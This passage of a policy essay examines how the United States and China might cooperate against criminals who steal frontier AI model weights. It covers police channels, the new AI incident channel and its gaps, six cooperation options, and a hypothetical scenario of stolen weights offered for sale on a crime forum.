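Deletion is the weakest step. Police can wipe the server and the disks and offer the gang's members shorter sentences for naming their customers, but they can't prove that no other copy exists. A court would also need China's evidence copy until the last appeal was over, and the United States couldn't tell whether China deleted it afterward. The lab could ask the police to destroy the file immediately and keep only the hash and the server's logs, but this would weaken the prosecution.

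A Chinese request for American help would be about as awkward. If a gang in Ohio held a Chinese lab's weights, the FBI would need enough evidence to get a warrant, and the Chinese lab would need its government's permission to send that evidence abroad. Beijing might decide not to ask, because the FBI is part of the US intelligence community and the NSA would be interested in an unreleased Chinese model.

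### Would the channel survive a quarrel?

One objection is that police cooperation depends on politics. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Chinese edition of the Global Times (2026) that cooperation shrinks when Washington puts more pressure on China. The 2022 suspension lasted about fifteen months, longer than the roughly six months that a particular set of weights is worth guarding.

China may also want something in return for cooperating. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the United States cut its "fentanyl tariff" on Chinese goods by ten percentage points. China might expect a similar concession for help with stolen models, such as fewer restrictions on chips. It might also ask for help with its own fugitives. Under a campaign called Fox Hunt, Chinese agents have pursued dissidents abroad as well as people accused of corruption, so the United States could not agree to every request.

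But both presidents now have some reason to protect this work. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the official list of results from their September 2026 summit included drug enforcement, with dozens of arrests in the two countries. This makes a sudden break less likely, but a crisis over Taiwan would probably still end the cooperation immediately.

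### Police who work with spies

The overlap between policing and spying seems a more serious problem. The Ministry of Public Security is the FBI's partner in all four working groups. In 2025, US prosecutors charged officers of the same ministry with directing the hackers at i-Soon. Jeff Crocker, a former FBI supervisor, told Winter that visits by Chinese police to American facilities are "great cover" for espionage. Patel replied that the FBI vets its visitors and takes countermeasures against spying.

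Those precautions may be enough for a drug case, where the evidence is of little use to Chinese intelligence, but they don't help if the evidence is a frontier model. An American request would reveal to the Chinese state where to find something it has probably wanted for years.

American officials would therefore have to decide whether they would rather the gang or the Chinese government had the weights. If they mainly feared terrorists, they should ask for help and accept that China would probably keep a copy. If they mainly feared China, they might say nothing, or hack the server themselves and delete the file. Hacking would be faster and reveal less than asking for help, but it would miss the disks in the apartment, and China would be furious if it found out. The choice would be easier if the gang had already offered the weights for sale, since Chinese intelligence could then buy them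 anyway.

### Arrests that come too late

Prosecution is also much slower than copying. With a connection of one gigabit per second, the gang could send the two terabytes to someone else in about four and a half hours. The cannabinoid case, which pleased both American and Chinese officials, took around a hundred days from the tip to the arrests. In that time, the gang could have sent more than 500 copies, one after another.

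A gang that wants to sell a model probably wouldn't send out nearly that many copies, because each buyer can become a competitor. The police may therefore have days or weeks to act, but probably not a hundred days.

They could do more by shutting down the server first and building the criminal case later. The gang would still have its disks, but it would need another expensive server to run the model, and cloud companies could watch for the same customers. The 2000 agreement lets either government tell the other, without making a formal request, that the proceeds or tools of a crime are on the other's territory. The United States could send only the server's address and the account's name, without revealing how the lab had found them.

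Such a tip would still point Chinese intelligence to the weights. But Chinese police could act on it within a day if they wanted to, and nobody would have to prove anything in court first. If the gang went even a few months without a server, it would lose much of its lead over open models.

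## What Washington and Beijing have agreed and what they could do next

Since September 2026, the United States and China have been setting up a direct channel for AI incidents. The two governments have published only a few sentences about it, so it is unclear whether a theft of weights would count as an incident. Police in one country could also send a tip about a server holding stolen weights to police in the other.

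### From Geneva to Washington

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans sent technical experts, headed by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) is more critical of the Americans, and concludes that neither delegation came from an institution that could test frontier models or had authority over them. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

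Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

On May 14, 2026, during the Beijing summit, Bessent made his remark about a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting hold of AI models. He added that he didn't think the two countries would be talking about AI if China were ahead. He also said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world", Lawder reported. Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Beijing treated the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but by June Washington had not officially announced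 it. Bessent's interview was still the only public account of what the talks were for.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, a few days before Xi's state visit. He told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc. In China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese side called the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive".

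China had accepted by the end of Xi's visit on September 25. The White House announced the result in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version followed within half a day. The table compares the passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
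| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Weights, theft or non-state actors | No mention | No mention |

The wording of the American and Chinese texts is so similar that the two teams probably drafted it together. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference hardly matters unless an official later argues that a stolen model need not be reported because it is not "super intelligent".

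The omission of non-state actors matters more. Bessent's protocol in May was entirely about them, but the September text doesn't mention them. The governments may have lost interest, or they may have wanted wording broad enough to cover the subject without arguing about it. AI doesn't seem to have dominated the summit either. Xinhua listed the dialogue seventh among eight results.

Within days, the two governments described different aims for wider AI diplomacy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance, Xinhua reported. A narrow US-China agreement on stolen weights would avoid this dispute because it would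 need no global body.

### What happened in Shenzhen

On November 10, Bessent said that at the next meeting the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

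The AI dialogue itself probably did not meet in November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. Neither this account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been postponed. But given what Bessent had said beforehand, the presidents' own conversation was probably the promised exchange. If so, they covered AI, trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan in an hour, and can't have said much about the security of model weights.

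The claim that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI is unconfirmed. It comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and may be a loose description of what the presidents said about human control. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent used the phrase, and nobody has published a list of guardrails. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add any. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

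Bessent did announce one agreement, but it concerns military AI, not stolen weights. He described it in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own targets would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

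In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In May he had warned about terrorists and criminals getting American models, but by November he was warning about Chinese ones. China's commerce ministry cited non-state actors in October, but in defense of its own export controls. Nearly seven months after Bessent's first interview, no published text from the talks mentions weights or non-state actors. Trump and Xi have another chance to address both in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

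### The unfinished incident channel

Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". So far the channel is mostly a plan. In November Bessent gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries have promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which is separate from the new channel.

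A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the governments had left open who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, and what either side should do after an alert.

Staffing the dialogue is difficult because neither country has one agency with both the skill to assess frontier models and the power to act. Bessent's Treasury leads for the United States because the dialogue grew out of trade talks, but his staff is small and doesn't usually work on AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience testing models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the labs and has no power over releases. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The NSA has both skill and influence, but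 Asia Society doubts that a spy agency should take part in the first talks. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the police and the intelligence service all have a claim to the role, and none is clearly in charge.

A channel for reporting thefts would need less expertise than one for judging whether a model is dangerous. The officer on duty would have to reach the right lab and the right police force quickly, at any hour. But if China's Ministry of State Security staffed the Chinese end, every American notice would go straight to the people who most want a copy of the stolen model. The foreign ministry would be a better choice, although the United States should assume that Chinese intelligence would soon see the notices.

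The labs also need to be part of the system. Manoj Harjani, the governance researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was missing. A government can't report a theft that the lab hasn't noticed or mentioned. OpenAI, for example, did not link the Hugging Face breach to its own models until a week after the breach ended.

Bessent has given two descriptions of what to report. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. A theft from an American lab would probably fit both. But if Chinese intelligence stole an American model and then lost it to a gang, China could say it had nothing to report under the second description, because the model wasn't Chinese. For weights, the two governments could adopt a more precise rule and report any case in which they had good reason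 to think that criminals had, or were about to get, a model more capable than any open one. The rule would apply regardless of who built the model or how it leaked.

The last gap concerns what the two countries do after an alert. Writing about the channel in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that the two countries need designated contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents, so that each can find out early what has happened and what the other intends.

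The Cold War example suggests this might take years. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, but only in 1971 did they agree to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement also required the country that owned the weapon to try to make it harmless. A lab can't make stolen weights harmless, so the country that receives an alert would have to do much of the work of limiting the harm.

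### Six options, from least to most trust

Most analysts who have written about the talks accept some form of cooperation but disagree about how much to try. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, is among the more ambitious. The table lists six options, starting with the one that requires the least trust.

| Option | What a government risks | Who favors it | Position in December 2026 |
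|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel action at home | Only its own money and time | Sheehan; MacCarthy and Schonander | Under way in both countries |
| Joint declaration | A promise the other side may not keep | MacCarthy and Schonander, if it comes naturally | None on weights |
| Notice of thefts | Confirming that a stolen file is real | Sun; Triolo | Channel agreed, rules missing |
| Exchange of good practice | Hints about its own defenses | MacCarthy and Schonander; Sheehan | Bessent expects it for model testing |
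| Joint pursuit of thieves | Leading the rival to the weights | None of these analysts specifically | No police group for stolen models |
| Shared defensive access or technology | Handing over a tool for attack | A Chinese think tank asked for it; Amodei refused | Blocked |

The order is approximate. Sharing very general security advice requires less trust than giving notice of a theft, because much of that advice is already public, but sharing detailed advice requires more.

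The parallel action Sheehan describes needs no agreement, so neither government has a reason to wait for the dialogue before making its labs guard their weights better. It is also compatible with a tough American policy toward China. McGuire, who wants tighter export controls, says even these would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

A joint declaration would add a little to this. MacCarthy and Schonander take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their model. In their view, each government had already decided for its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. A similar statement could say that both governments will try to keep stolen frontier weights from criminal and terrorist groups. It wouldn't stop a thief, but a provincial police bureau would know from it what Beijing expected when a contractor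 was found with a stolen model, and an American official could cite it when sending China a warning.

Triolo comes closest to proposing cooperation on weights, suggesting that the two governments could set up a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines on several subjects, including model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander replied in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. They suggested that each side might promise to contact the other if something urgent happened between meetings. The September agreement goes further than that by setting up a dedicated channel, but it doesn't define any red lines.

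Theft is probably the easiest of Triolo's subjects to agree on. A red line on AI-enabled hacking would restrict both countries' spies, and the two governments would keep arguing over where to draw it. A duty to warn each other about weights on sale to criminals would hardly restrict spying.

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share good practice in testing models, reducing risks and hardening systems against attack, without either side having to offer anything in return. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, which would also heed RAND's warning about techniques that make models more capable. Asia Society thinks weapons risks, especially biological and nuclear ones, may be the easiest first subject because neither country wants third parties to have such weapons. Hacking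 is harder to discuss while each country accuses the other of it. Weight security is closely related to hacking, so it is harder to discuss for the same reason.

McGuire instead wants agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such a deal would depend more on pressure and verification than on trust. MacCarthy and Schonander reject it because they oppose any negotiation. Amodei is closer to McGuire. He thinks slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, but has also written that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". The dispute about bargaining matters less for protecting weights, because a country can send a useful warning without first getting a concession.

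Joint pursuit would usually follow a notice and requires more trust than the notice does, because the police who seize a server also get a copy of the model.

### Chinese access to American models

Shared defensive access would let Chinese institutions use an American model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. So far the Americans have refused. After announcing Mythos in April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the model to secure their software. By July it had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos and Amodei turned it down.

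The US government then went further with an order on June 12, since partly lifted, that restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreigners, including allies. According to Asia Society, officials worried that foreign adversaries and non-state actors could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Bessent had expressed much the same fear in May, but Washington responded with a blanket restriction on foreigners instead of working with Beijing. Asia Society suggests the episode may have pushed companies and governments abroad toward Chinese open models, which Washington can't switch off.

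Triolo calls Chinese access to the best American models "politically radioactive" in Washington, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave it off the agenda. Amodei's refusal is easy to defend, because a spy can use a model to find flaws just as a bank's security team can, and Anthropic couldn't have checked what the think tank did with the results.

The refusal does harm the shared interest. If a gang stole Mythos 5, Chinese hospitals would face it without having had the same chance to fix their systems first. They already get some of the benefit, since a patch for a widely used program protects its users in both countries. American labs could extend this by looking for flaws in open-source software that Chinese institutions rely on and reporting them to its maintainers. China would then get the fixes without the model. This may also be politically realistic, since the former US officials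 in Kimmel's survey were fairly optimistic about talks on fixing open-source software.

### Three days with a frontier model for sale

Suppose someone on a Russian-language crime forum offers to sell the weights of an American lab's newest model for $5 million in cryptocurrency. The model is better at hacking than any open model. To prove they have the weights, the seller posts ten thousand of them, with their positions in the file.

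On Monday, the lab compares the numbers in the seller's post with its own file, finds that they match, and calls the FBI. By evening the US government knows that the offer is probably genuine, but not who the seller is or how many copies exist. Chinese intelligence has seen the same post but can't check the numbers unless it has already stolen a copy. It may know more about the seller. Suppose he is a contractor in Chengdu who has worked for a provincial security bureau, and someone at the bureau recognizes his username. The officials in Beijing who would handle an alert may not have heard that yet.

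Washington wants to hide that the file is real. Crime forums are full of fakes, and buyers' doubts keep them from paying. A notice through the incident channel would confirm to Chinese intelligence that the file is real, but it would also allow Chinese police to look for the seller and Chinese cloud companies to watch for new customers who suddenly want large servers. Beijing wants to hide the contractor's past work and any stolen copy it already has. Naming him early would make it much harder for Washington to claim later that China had ordered the theft, and would lower the risk of a gang using the model on Chinese companies.

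The two governments could agree in advance to report every plausible offer of frontier weights to each other before checking whether the weights are real. This would reduce Washington's problem, because a notice would not confirm that the weights were real. Most notices would be false alarms, which might make staff careless, but they would also give both sides practice in using the channel.

On Tuesday, the seller lets bidders send questions to the model and shows them the answers. A ransomware gang is interested, and so is a company that may be buying for Chinese intelligence. The United States has no agreement with China for such a case, so American officials now have to decide whether to tell Beijing what they know.

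Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the United States says nothing, Chinese intelligence has a 60 percent chance of getting the weights and the gang has a 70 percent chance. A notice would raise China's chance to 80 percent and lower the gang's to 40 percent. If the gang's having the model would do the United States 100 units of harm, the notice reduces the expected harm by 30. If China's having it would do 50 units of harm, the notice adds 10, so the United States should send it. If China's having it would do 200 units, the notice adds 40, and the United States should stay silent. The two choices are equal at 150. If Chinese intelligence were certain to buy the weights anyway, a notice would give it nothing new, and the United States should clearly send one.

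China could quietly buy the weights, arrest the seller the next day and present the arrest as cooperation. This option is tempting for China and hard for the United States to prevent. Washington would have good reason to be both grateful and suspicious. The arrest would still make both countries safer, as long as the police reached the seller before the gang paid him.

On Wednesday, the post disappears. That night, attacks shut down a container port in Ningbo and a chain of hospitals in Texas. The FBI suspects that the gang has bought the model. Chinese investigators find that the attack on their port was unusually skillful and that some of the code looks like an American model wrote it. If Washington has said nothing, they might reasonably suspect the NSA, which is the kind of mistake that worries LaRoche. A notice on Monday would have given them another explanation, although a suspicious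 official might take it for a cover story prepared in advance.

Washington now has much less to hide, because the attacks have shown that the model is real. It also has more to gain by telling China, which might otherwise retaliate for something the United States didn't do. The lab can run its own copy of the model on the kinds of software that the port and the hospitals use, find the flaws that the gang is likely to find, and send both countries a list. To get useful help, China would have to tell the Americans what systems the port runs, which it would rather not do. China might also have traffic records that would lead the FBI to the gang's servers.

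If the stolen model were Chinese, the two governments' incentives would mostly be reversed. But unless the model was closed, American intelligence would be less eager to buy it than Chinese intelligence would be to buy an American one, and Beijing would have little to protect if the lab had planned to publish the weights soon anyway.

A notice sent by Washington on Monday would do the most good but also reveal the most. By Wednesday it would be easy to send but too late to stop the sale. An official who has to decide alone at midnight will probably wait for more information. The two governments therefore need to agree before the first real case on what they will report, and the meeting in Miami is the next obvious occasion to start.
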